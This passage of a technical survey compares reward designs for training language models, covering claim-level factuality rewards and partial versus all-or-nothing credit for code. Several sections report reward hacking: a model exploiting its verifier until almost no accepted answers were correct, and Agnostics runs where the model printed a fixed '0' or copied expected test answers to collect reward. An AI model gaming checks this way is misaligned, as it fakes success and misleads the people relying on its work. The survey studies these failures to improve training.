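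Li, Wang and colleagues compared this reward with FActScore, an older measure of the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. All the models in the table started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. LongWiki and Factory are sets of questions that need long answers. F1 combines precision and recall using the VeriScore formula.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongWiki F1 | Factory F1 |
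|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.494 | 0.175 |
| FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 0.510 | 0.184 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.610 | 0.247 |
| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 0.651 | 0.242 |

Adding the number of claims to the FActScore reward achieved about 70% of KLCF's advantage on LongWiki and did slightly better than KLCF on Factory. So having some incentive for recall matters more than the checklist, although the checklist gives higher precision on both sets.

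Training a base model on each part of the reward separately shows the trade-off between precision and recall most clearly. Rewarding only truthfulness raised precision on LongWiki from 0.435 to 0.724 but lowered recall from 0.661 to 0.369. Rewarding only the checklist raised recall slightly, to 0.678, and lowered precision to 0.424. The best mix of the two reached a precision of 0.681 and a recall of 0.552.

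The checklist contains only facts that the base model produced at least once in eight attempts. Training on it can make the model state these facts more reliably, but facts outside the checklist don't count toward recall.

A reward for coverage alone fails in the opposite way, because a response can cover every required item and still be full of errors or filler. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this for training on rubrics, which list what a good response should contain. It defines precision as the share of a response's units that are both correct and necessary, so true but irrelevant statements earn no credit. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage. With equal weights, a response with full coverage and 20% precision gets 0.33, where a plain average would give 0.60.

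### Leaving sentences out of a preference pair

An averaged score still applies to every word, so ordinary DPO reinforces the errors in the preferred response and discourages the correct sentences in the rejected one. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves those errors and correct sentences out of the update.

This works because the log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over sentences:

log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = Σ log[π(s_i)/π₀(s_i)]

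Here s_i is sentence i, and its probability depends on the prompt and the sentences before it. Mask-DPO keeps only the terms for correct sentences in the preferred response and only the terms for incorrect sentences in the rejected one. If the preferred response has eight correct sentences and two wrong ones, and the rejected response has five of each, training raises the probability of the eight correct sentences in the preferred response, lowers the probability of the five wrong ones in the rejected response, and omits the terms for the other seven. Those seven remain in the context, so the model can still learn to write a correct sentence after a false one.

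Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions from ANAH, a collection for studying factual errors. An annotator model, ANAH-v2, marked each sentence. They compared Mask-DPO with ordinary DPO and with FactTune, the method that Tian and colleagues used to rank biographies by their share of correct claims:

| Training | ANAH questions, graded by ANAH-v2 | ANAH questions, graded by FActScore | Biographies, graded by FActScore |
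|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

Masking adds nine points over ordinary DPO when ANAH-v2 grades the outputs, but ANAH-v2 also labeled the training data. On FActScore, a more independent measure, masking adds two points.

On biographies, Mask-DPO scores only 1.4 points higher than FactTune. It reduced the number of correct facts per biography from 16.8 to 12.2, compared with 15.9 for FactTune, and the number of wrong facts from 31.6 to 15.2. Protecting correct sentences from punishment evidently doesn't stop a model from writing less.

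The source of the pairs mattered even more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues sampled responses from a different model, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.4%. When they gave the model a reference document only while it wrote the preferred responses, the score fell to 39.4%, below where it started.

### Different advantages within one response

Reinforcement learning can make the same distinction by giving different tokens different advantages. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces FSPO, which does this for reasoning models. A verifier compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with supplied evidence and scores it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to a score of 1 or 0 for the final answer, and GRPO turns the total into an advantage A. FSPO then gives every token in a supported sentence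 an advantage of +|A| and every token in a contradicted sentence −|A|. Tokens in neutral sentences keep A.

In the Coogler group, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If one of those answers contained a correct sentence about the screenplay and a separate sentence with the wrong date, FSPO would give the first sentence +0.58 and the second −0.58. If a single sentence contained both claims, all of it would get −0.58.

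Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 maths problems. Their best model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, went from 38% to 58% truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and from 48% to 83% on HaluEval-QA, where the model has to recognise false answers. Those gains are over the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might have produced much of the improvement. Li and Ng also compared FSPO with GRPO using the answer score alone and with GRPO using the averaged factuality term as well. FSPO stayed ahead of both throughout training on HaluEval-QA and a maths test.

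A later comparison was much less favourable. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, trained two smaller models with several methods on a similar mixture of data. The first and third columns of results give the average over four factual tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: factual tests | Qwen2.5-3B: MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B: factual tests | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 32.2 | 13.5 | 27.2 |
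| GRPO, answer and format only | 23.2 | 53.2 | 18.0 | 41.2 |
| KnowRL (one factual score per response) | 22.7 | 51.8 | 18.0 | 41.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 36.2 | 16.2 | 40.4 |
| FaithRL (credit per reasoning step) | 23.6 | 53.8 | 18.4 | 41.8 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 63.2 | 20.6 | 47.8 |

FSPO did worse than GRPO trained without factual supervision. Researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own methods, but this result makes it hard to be very confident that sentence-level credit caused FSPO's original gains.

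FARCA also uses both an averaged factual score and local credit. Unlike FSPO, it splits sentences into single facts and traces each fact to its own tokens, so the date and the film's title can get different advantages in the same sentence. It also treats some verdicts as more reliable than others.

#### Weighting a verdict by its reliability

FARCA's verifier gives each fact a support score between 0 and 1, which the method rescales to r, between −1 and 1. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If r hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence. The size of the change, Δ, sets a weight

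w = S((Δ − 0.16)/0.2)

where S is the logistic function from the DPO loss and 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. The new advantage for the fact's tokens is

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Suppose a response has A = −0.58 and contains a fact with r = 0.9. If removing the evidence drops r to −0.4, then w is almost 1 and the fact's tokens get an advantage of about +0.52. If r drops only to 0.8, then w is 0.43 and the advantage is −0.11, so training still discourages the fact, but much less than the rest of the response. If r doesn't change, w is still 0.31.

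Xie and colleagues tested the idea on human-labelled claims and found that accuracy rose steadily with Δ for three verifiers. In training, about 11% of factual spans had an advantage of the opposite sign to the rest of the response.

When Xie and colleagues spread credit over whole sentences, Qwen2.5-3B's average over the factual tests fell from 25.4 to 24.4. It fell by the same amount when they trusted every verdict fully. Both versions still scored above GRPO's 23.2. Xie and colleagues didn't test the averaged score without any local credit, so how much of the gain comes from that score is unknown. The ten-point gain on MATH-500 is puzzling, because the maths problems got ordinary GRPO training without fact-checking. Either the benefit carried over from the factual questions or the runs differed in some other way.

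#### Credit that doesn't depend on the group

FSPO and FARCA set the size of each push from the response's advantage, so a correct fact gets a stronger push when it appears in an unusually bad response. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets token advantages directly, without using the group. For a response with N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, each wrong token gets −1, each supported token gets N⁻/N⁺, and other tokens get 0. With 10 wrong tokens and 400 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.025, and the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. A response with no errors gets no push, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe claims.

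The method also penalizes only the wrong part of a claim. In the claim that revenue fell by 11.4%, if the figure is the mistake, only "11.4%" gets −1.

Li, Guo and colleagues designed BALTO around a measurement of Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions. On average, only 2.8% of tokens were wrong, yet 95% of groups of eight answers contained at least one faulty answer. Across three benchmarks and two Qwen3 models, BALTO scored on average 3.1 points higher on faithfulness than the strongest other training method in each case. A combined measure of faithfulness and informativeness rose by 2.7 points.

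The BALTO paper also proves that BALTO's updates are less noisy than those of GRPO with a strict score if four times the average of (N⁻)² is less than the response length. At an error share of 2.8%, that condition fails for answers longer than about 330 tokens. Longer answers may still get less noisy updates, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### The cost of checking, and wrong verdicts

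Checking claims one by one takes even more computation than the number of verifier calls suggests, because it also involves looking up evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues found that scoring one response with VeriScore took an average of 33 searches and 334,000 input tokens. Their checklist reward needed no searches and about 1,450 tokens, after a one-time preparation of 20 hours. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds, but they used 32 H100 processors to check claims, as many as they used to update the model. FARCA verifies every fact twice and uses GPT-4o to extract the facts.

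Per-claim scores are less sensitive to random verifier mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects 3% of correct claims, a perfect 30-claim answer still scores 0.97 on average, whereas an all-or-nothing score based on the same verdicts would be 1 only 40% of the time.

GRPO can undo this benefit by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose each of the eight answers in a group consists of 30 correct claims, and the verifier wrongly rejects one claim in one answer. That answer scores 0.967 and the other seven score 1. After the division, its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the group mean without dividing, as Dr. GRPO does. In this example, the advantage would then be about −0.03.

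Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that already exploited its verifier in 56% of test responses. After GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. FARCA's weighting can reduce the influence of a verdict that doesn't depend on the evidence, but it can't detect a verifier that consistently misreads the evidence.

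### When averaged claims still leave a uniform group

Averaging the scores of individual claims makes it rare for every long answer in a group to get the same score. If a group has eight answers, each with 20 independent claims that are 90% likely to be right, all eight get the same score in 35% of groups under all-or-nothing scoring, but in fewer than one in 10,000 under averaging. With only one claim per answer, the two methods give identical scores, and all eight answers tie in 43% of groups.

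The remaining ties mostly occur at the extremes. If the model has learned nothing about an obscure person, every claim in every answer may be wrong and all the averages are 0, while for a subject it has learned perfectly they are all 1. An extra term can break such ties, though not necessarily in favour of accuracy. With F/(T + 1), the longest answer in a flawless group scores highest, and with a relevance term, the top score in an entirely false group goes to the answer that the judge rates highest.

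Local credit that only redistributes an existing advantage doesn't help when every answer in a group gets the same total score. Li and Ng argue that FSPO always provides a gradient when the evidence supports or contradicts a sentence, even if the final answer is wrong. But FSPO assigns +|A| or −|A|, where A is the answer's advantage, and both are zero when A is zero, so their argument holds only if the total scores in the group differ. The same applies to FARCA. Mask-DPO needs two responses with different shares of correct sentences. BALTO can learn from a group in which every answer contains an error, but not from a group without errors.

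*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem differently for agents that search the web over many turns. Each training question comes with a list of facts needed to answer it, and the turn that first finds one of them gets credit for it. The method compares each turn with others at which the agent had already found the same facts. If there are too few, it uses turns at which the agent had found the same number of facts or, failing that, all turns for the question. This credit is added to the ordinary advantage, so training can still favour searches that found a listed fact when every final answer in the group is wrong. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method scored 45.9 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, compared with 34.8 for GRPO, and the gains on four other search benchmarks ranged from 1.3 to 6.8 points.

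## Programs that must pass every test: all-or-nothing reward against pass rate

Code is well suited to comparing partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward, because running a program's tests produces both scores and no language model has to extract or judge claims. Li and colleagues trained the same models with each reward, and rewarding the pass rate did not produce better models. It should have if the main problem with the all-or-nothing reward were that it gives every sample in too many groups the same score.

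### Changing only the reward

The training set had 3,521 problems: 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset and 880 from LiveCodeBench, two collections of short programming puzzles with tests. The 403 test problems came from later dates. Each run made 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 sampled programs per problem. A run therefore sampled about 786,000 programs and made about 14 passes over the training problems.

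The learning rate, sampling temperature and everything else stayed the same between runs, and none used a KL penalty. The three models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (which learned to reason from a larger model's output) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (which isn't a reasoning model).

The 7B distilled model also went through both kinds of training with a second algorithm, reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group:

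A_i = r_i − (average of the other G − 1 scores) = G/(G − 1) × (r_i − mean)

With 16 samples, RLOO's advantages are 16/15 times Dr. GRPO's, so the two methods are nearly the same. Neither divides by the standard deviation, and this matters more for partial credit than for right-or-wrong marks. Suppose 15 programs pass 10% of the tests and one passes 20%. GRPO gives the best program an advantage of +3.87, exactly what it would get if it passed every test and the others passed none. RLOO gives it 0.10, a tenth of what it would give in that case.

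### Faster at first, level or behind at the end

Under GRPO, the distilled model improved faster with the pass-rate reward early in training. The lead then disappeared. Under RLOO there was much less of an early lead, and Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation had been magnifying small differences between failing programs. Final scores, averaged over all test problems, were:

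| Model and algorithm | Reward | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, GRPO | All-or-nothing | 40.6% | 50.6% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| | Pass rate | 40.9% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Distilled 7B, RLOO | All-or-nothing | 41.0% | 50.7% | 54.8% | 58.8% |
| | Pass rate | 40.8% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | All-or-nothing | 46.4% | 53.9% | 56.6% | 59.1% |
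| | Pass rate | 44.2% | 52.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | All-or-nothing | 22.9% | 26.9% | 28.8% | 30.5% |
| | Pass rate | 22.8% | 26.6% | 27.8% | 28.8% |

At pass@1 the two rewards score about the same except on Qwen3-4B, where the strict reward leads by 2.2 points. At pass@16 the strict reward leads in all four comparisons, by about two points each time. None of these gaps is convincing on its own. For the distilled model under GRPO, only the strict run solved 15 of the test problems and only the pass-rate run solved 8 others, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Four gaps in the same direction are better evidence, though all four comparisons use the same test problems. The results suggest that partial credit didn't help and may have slightly lowered scores.

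The same problem-by-problem count shows how similar the two trained models were. It treats a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passes every test:

| | Solved under both rewards | Solved under neither | Solved under only one | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 2,650 | 774 | 97 (52 and 45) | 97% |
| Test problems | 216 | 164 | 23 (15 strict, 8 pass rate) | 94% |

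Two unrelated models that each solved 77% of the training problems would agree on 64% of them, so 97% agreement is very high. Some of the 97 disagreements must also be sampling luck, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of 16 attempts 44% of the time. The 774 problems that neither run solved matter most, because partial credit is supposed to help when no sample passes every test and the all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. After fourteen passes over the data, the run with the pass-rate reward had solved about 50 problems that the other run missed, and missed about 50 that the other run solved.

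An earlier experiment on a larger model had a similar result. In *Magistral*, a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. Training with the pass rate was faster and discarded only a third as much data for lack of varied scores. But the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained with the all-or-nothing reward. Its answers also lengthened more slowly during training, and the report elsewhere links longer answers to better performance.

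*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found the opposite. A model rewarded by pass rate reached 61.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 59.2 with the strict reward. But those runs lasted only 100 steps, and an early lead is what Li and colleagues saw too, before it faded. (*Klear-Reasoner* also counts the higher average reward during training as a point in favour of partial credit. It isn't one, since the pass rate of a program is never lower than its all-or-nothing score.)

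### Two repairs that changed little

The pass rate counts an easy test as much as a hard one, which may be a fault. Li and colleagues therefore tried a weighted version, modelled on the difficulty-based reward in *MiMo* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Xiaomi. They had three models of different strength write solutions to each problem and recorded how often each test was passed, giving the stronger models' results more weight. They then ranked each problem's tests from least to most often passed, split them into thirds (hard, medium and easy), and gave more reward for passing harder tests. The distilled model finished at 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16, no better than with the plain pass rate. Some details of the original method are unpublished, so this result doesn't settle whether *MiMo*'s own version works.

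The other repair, a warm-up, used pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates to keep its early speed, then the strict reward for the remaining 512 to avoid pass rate's later bias. It ended at 40.6% pass@1 and 57.8% pass@16, the same as the strict reward alone.

Warming up on the pass rate can make the strict reward work even when the model starts with no successes. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles written in an invented programming language. The model had failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle in the family. With the strict reward alone, it learned nothing. With the pass rate alone, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. When they switched from a pass-rate warm-up to the strict reward, its success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply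 to nearly 100%.

Each training step in the puzzle experiment sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps. The strict reward can improve a model from successes this rare, as long as there are some. The models in the other comparison already solved many of their training problems, so the strict reward had correct programs to reinforce from the start. All the puzzles in a family also require the same trick, so a rare success on one helps with the rest. On a harder puzzle family, the same warm-up failed. The pass rate rose slowly and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test.

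### A dense signal

Tests on the same program tend to pass or fail together, but not so consistently that the pass rate was almost the same as the all-or-nothing reward. In the distilled model's pass-rate run, Li and colleagues found that 22.5% of the groups whose scores differed at all contained just two distinct scores, and 77.5% contained three or more. Similarity between the two rewards therefore doesn't seem to explain the pass rate's disappointing results.

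So the signal really was denser. The remaining possibility is that it pointed the wrong way, or in no consistent direction.

### One update, measured against a known solution

To see where partial credit pushes a model, Li and colleagues adapted a method from Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, who track how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. The probe goes like this:

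1. Take an early checkpoint of the distilled model from its pass-rate run.
2. Find problems where none of the 16 sampled programs passes every test.
3. Have a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, attempt each of those problems, and keep the ones for which it produces a fully correct program. This left 392 problems, each with a reference solution.
4. Record the log-probability that the checkpoint assigns to the reference solution.
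5. Compute the 16 advantages from the pass rates and make one small GRPO update on that group alone.
6. Record the log-probability of the reference solution again. The difference is the result.

The reference solution never enters the real training. It serves only as a marker for where a correct program lies.

For a small step of size η, calculus gives the approximate result:

change ≈ η × Σ A_i × K_i

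K_i is the overlap between the gradient of sampled program i and that of the reference solution, which is correct. It measures how much raising the probability of program i also raises the probability of the reference. The advantages in a group add to zero, so if all 16 programs had the same K, the sum of each advantage times its K would also be zero. The update helps only if programs with higher pass rates also tend to have higher K.

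Suppose two of four programs have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. If the high scorers have K values of 5 and 5 and the low scorers 1 and 1, the sum is 5 + 5 − 1 − 1 = 8. If each pair has one program at 5 and one at 1, the sum is 5 + 1 − 5 − 1 = 0. The scores vary equally in both cases and every program gets a push, but in the second case the pushes cancel.

The actual result was close to the second case. Across the 392 problems, the change in log-probability clustered tightly around zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues repeated the update after adding a correct program to each group, a reworded copy of the reference so that the probe wouldn't simply measure the model memorizing the same text:

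| Reward | Correct program added to the group | Change in the reference's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | No | Exactly none, since every advantage is 0 |
| Pass rate | No | Almost none |
| All-or-nothing | Yes | Clearly more positive |
| Pass rate | Yes | Clearly more positive |

The first two rows show that on a problem with no successes, the strict reward has no effect, and the pass rate changes the model but does almost nothing useful. The results in the last two rows are nearly guaranteed, because training on a reworded solution makes the original more likely. They show that the probe can detect a change when there is one.

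Li and colleagues then applied the 16 advantages one at a time, each from the same starting point, on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, the updates from some programs raised the probability of the reference and the updates from others lowered it. The near-zero total therefore comes at least partly from larger effects that cancel.

The probe can miss some of what an update teaches. It tracks only one correct program per problem, and an update might make a different correct program more likely. It also measures only the problem that the update came from, so it would miss any effect on other problems, such as better input handling. Something like this probably happened, because the pass-rate run learned faster at first, which is hard to explain if its updates had no benefit. A tiny average gain per update could also add up over hundreds of updates.

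### The slow program that passes 84% of tests

In one of the published examples, the program is given a grid of whole numbers. For each cell, it must return the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12345.

One sampled program multiplied all the numbers in the grid together and divided the product by each cell in turn. The arithmetic is correct, but the method is too slow for large grids. The product of 100,000 nine-digit numbers is about 900,000 digits long, and the program would have to divide it 100,000 times. The program passed 84% of the tests and ran out of time on the rest. Taking remainders along the way would keep the product small, but ordinary division doesn't work on remainders. A sound method avoids division by multiplying the product of all cells before a given cell by the product of all cells after it.

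Another program from the same group was closer to a working solution but contained a logical error and had a lower pass rate. The pass-rate reward can therefore give the slow program the larger advantage, which trains the model toward a method that can't pass every test without a rewrite and away from one that needs a small fix. The strict reward gives both programs 0.

A high partial score also distorts groups that already contain a success. Suppose one program of 16 passes everything, seven pass 84% and eight pass nothing:

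| | Advantage under the strict reward | Advantage under the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The correct program | +3.87 | +1.32 |
| Each of the seven at 84% | −0.26 | +0.95 |
| Each of the eight at 0% | −0.26 | −1.00 |

With the pass rate, the seven flawed programs together get about five times as much upward push as the correct one. That may be fine if they are near-misses of the right method, but if they all use the slow method, the model learns the slow method. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens in groups that contain a correct program, but it would be one way for the denser reward to perform slightly worse.

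### How often a worse program scores higher

To count such cases, they gave DeepSeek-R1 each failed program with the problem and the reference solution, and asked it why the program was wrong. They classed a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on fitting the tests, or was too slow.

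Of the 392 problems, 318 had at least one harmful program and one helpful program. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), the group contained both a harmful program with a positive advantage and a helpful program with a negative one, so training made the harmful program more likely and the helpful one less likely.

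The 57.4% is less bad than it sounds, because a group of 16 programs shows the conflict if just one helpful and one harmful program fall on the wrong side of the average. Suppose a group has three helpful and three harmful programs, and the pass rate puts each on the correct side 70% of the time, independently. Even with that fairly good accuracy, 43% of such groups would show the conflict. The 36.5% is more informative. If the pass rate carried no information and the two kinds were equally common, that figure would be near 50%, or somewhat lower because of ties. So the pass rate seems to carry a little information about how close a program is to correct.

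Both figures also depend on which failures a model labels as helpful, one of them heavily. Li and colleagues reran the analysis with reworded instructions and with GPT-5.4 as a second judge. The 36.5% figure was fairly stable, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%, but the 57.4% was the highest of eight results. It fell to 41.9% when DeepSeek-R1's prompt left out each program's pass rate, to 21.7% when the prompt required strong evidence to label a program harmful, and to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4. A fairer summary is that somewhere between a fifth and a half of the groups contain a conflict. The labels themselves are also debatable, since a slow but correct method is sometimes a step toward a fast one.

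### Where the result may not hold

The models had at most seven billion parameters and wrote short Python programs to solve self-contained puzzles. Every run used the same settings, so the runs rewarded by pass rate could have done better with a different learning rate. Neither GRPO nor RLOO trains a value model, the second network that PPO uses to predict scores. An algorithm that trains one might make better use of partial credit.

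If one faulty test rejects correct programs, the strict reward gives them all 0, while the pass rate still ranks them near the top. The LeetCode tests in this comparison had been checked against known solutions, so the strict reward avoided that problem. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that a stepwise form of partial credit beat the strict reward on LiveCodeBench and recommends it especially where nobody has filtered out invalid tests.

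The raw pass rate also worked poorly as a reward in the one direct test so far with a larger model and more realistic work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole software projects in *CodeLift*. With the raw pass rate as the reward, performance collapsed early in training. Performance still dropped clearly with fixed difficulty weights, but a weighting that changed with the model's own results beat the all-or-nothing reward.

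## Partial credit for code: how it is exploited and how it is reweighted

Partial credit can do harm if a trivial program earns some of it, because the model can learn to write that program. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Agnostics* when they trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a scripting language that is scarce in training data. They used GRPO with groups of 32 on 5,369 competitive programming problems. Their standard reward was all-or-nothing, but in two extra runs they also gave 0.2 to a program that ran without errors and printed a wrong answer.

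The model often announced a "draft" answer and then submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". In both runs, the average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. The scores below count only programs that passed every test:

| Training | LiveCodeBench problems, in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems, in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – |
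| Strict reward | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

The LiveCodeBench gap is weak evidence, because two other strict runs with the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop of about ten points on the Codeforces problems, which resemble the training data most closely, is much harder to attribute to chance.

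### When printing "0" pays

Suppose an honest attempt passes every test with probability p and crashes or times out with probability c. Otherwise it runs and gives a wrong answer. Its expected reward is

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c)

The fixed string earns a sure 0.2, which is more than the honest attempt whenever

p < c/4

If 40% of honest attempts crash, printing "0" earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on every problem that the model solves less than 10% of the time. Printing "0" has no advantage if honest attempts never crash. It also has none if the solve rate p is 20% or more, because p and the crash rate c can't add up to more than 1. The untrained model's 11% solve rate is an average, and on the hardest problems p is close to 0, so even occasional crashes make printing "0" the better choice.

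A smaller bonus would help less than this calculation suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a group of 32 has no correct program, and half the programs run while half crash, the advantages are +1 for those that run and −1 for those that crash, whether running earns 0.2 or 0.002.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, the examples shown with a problem. The model was then likely to copy the expected answers into its code. They decided against partial credit of either kind.

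### Easy tests outnumber hard ones

A fixed string earns little from the pass rate because it has to match a test's expected output. The pass rate has a different weakness, which is that easy tests can dominate it. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write programs for TACO, a large collection of programming problems, and called a test easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. Before training, over 90% of the tests were easy on 53% of the problems. The share of such problems was 58% and 57% in two other collections. Training made the imbalance worse because tests of medium difficulty became easy too.

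To see the effect, give each test j a weight w_j and let ρ_j be the share of the group's programs that pass it. A program's score is the total weight of the tests it passes, and the group's average score is the sum of w_j × ρ_j. Subtracting one from the other gives the program's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation:

A = Σ w_j × (x_j − ρ_j)

where x_j is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails. A test that every program passes contributes nothing. Failing a test that 90% of programs pass costs 0.9 × w_j, and passing a test that only 10% pass earns 0.9 × w_j. The pass rate weights all tests equally, so one success on a hard test makes up for only one failure on an easy test. Most suites contain far more easy tests than hard ones, so the advantage depends mostly on the easy ones.

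### How VeRPO sets its weights

Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a method called VeRPO, which recalculates the weights for every group:

w_j = e^(−2ρ_j) / N_j

The numerator gives more credit for tests that few programs pass. The denominator is the density correction, an estimate of how many tests in the suite are about as hard as test j:

N_j = Σ_k exp( −(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ² )

Each test k adds nearly 1 if its pass rate is close to that of test j and nearly 0 if it is far away, with σ setting how close is close. (VeRPO also adds a tiny constant to N_j for numerical stability.)

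Suppose a problem has ten tests, nine easy and one hard, and the model writes ten programs. Eight of them pass all nine easy tests and fail the hard one. Another passes the hard test but only three of the easy ones. The last passes the other six easy tests. Nine programs out of ten then pass each easy test, and one in ten passes the hard test. Without the density correction, each easy test has a weight of e^(−1.8), or 0.165, and the hard one has 0.819. The nine easy tests still add up to 1.49, nearly twice the weight of the hard one. Dividing by N_j brings their total down to 0.165. The advantages are:

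| Programs | Tests passed | Pass rate | Difficulty weights only | With density correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 9 easy | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| One | 3 easy, 1 hard | −0.42 | −0.11 | +0.64 |
| One | 6 easy | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.12 |

Training on the pass rate discourages the only program that solves the hard test, and so does training on the difficulty weights alone. With the density correction added, training encourages only that program.

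That may or may not be a good thing. The program could have the right algorithm but a bug on simple inputs, or it could have passed the hard test by luck, for instance by printing "−1" on the only input without a solution. The weights offer some protection against lucky passes, because if training makes such programs common, ρ for that test rises and its weight falls.

VeRPO also adds an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test. The model can have up to four attempts at a problem, with the test results shown after each, and this reward shrinks by 5% per attempt. VeRPO calculates an advantage from each of the two rewards and adds them together, without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, no program passes every test, so the second advantage is 0 for all ten. If one program passed every test on a single attempt, its second advantage would be about 0.86, and that of each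 other program would be about -0.10.

### What the weights gained

With the strict reward, 60% to 70% of groups were uniform. The plain pass rate reduced this share substantially, and VeRPO kept it below 25% for most of training. The scores didn't follow the number of usable groups, however. These are pass@1 results for Qwen3-8B with up to four attempts per problem:

| Reward | HumanEval Plus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
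|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 91.23 | 60.91 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Pass rate alone | 91.69 | 59.45 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| VeRPO's all-tests reward alone | 91.58 | 61.58 | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Pass rate and all-tests reward | 92.14 | 61.23 | 44.34 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| VeRPO | 93.14 | 62.52 | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |
| VeRPO's gain over strict | +1.91 | +1.61 | +2.37 | +2.57 | +8.83 |

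The plain pass rate did worse than the strict reward on three of the five benchmarks, including Codeforces, despite leaving fewer groups uniform.

Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.83-point gain on Codeforces. VeRPO's all-tests reward, which favours solving the problem in fewer attempts, accounts for 3.07 points by itself. Adding the plain pass rate contributes another 1.07, and replacing the pass rate with VeRPO's weights adds the remaining 4.69. So the weights matter more than partial credit itself, at least on this benchmark.

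The gains also vary widely between settings. When the model was trained and tested with a single attempt per problem, VeRPO's average lead over the strict reward was only 1.26 points. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the lead on Codeforces was 2.86 points, and the largest gain, 6.29 points, came on LiveCodeBench instead. VeRPO scored higher in each case, but the 8.83-point gain is a poor guide to what another developer should expect.

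Li and colleagues' weights brought no gain over the plain pass rate, but they were set before training, using results from other models. In *CodeLift*, fixed weights hurt, while weights that changed with the model's results helped. A test that is hard at the start may be easy a hundred steps later, and fixed weights keep giving extra credit for passing it.

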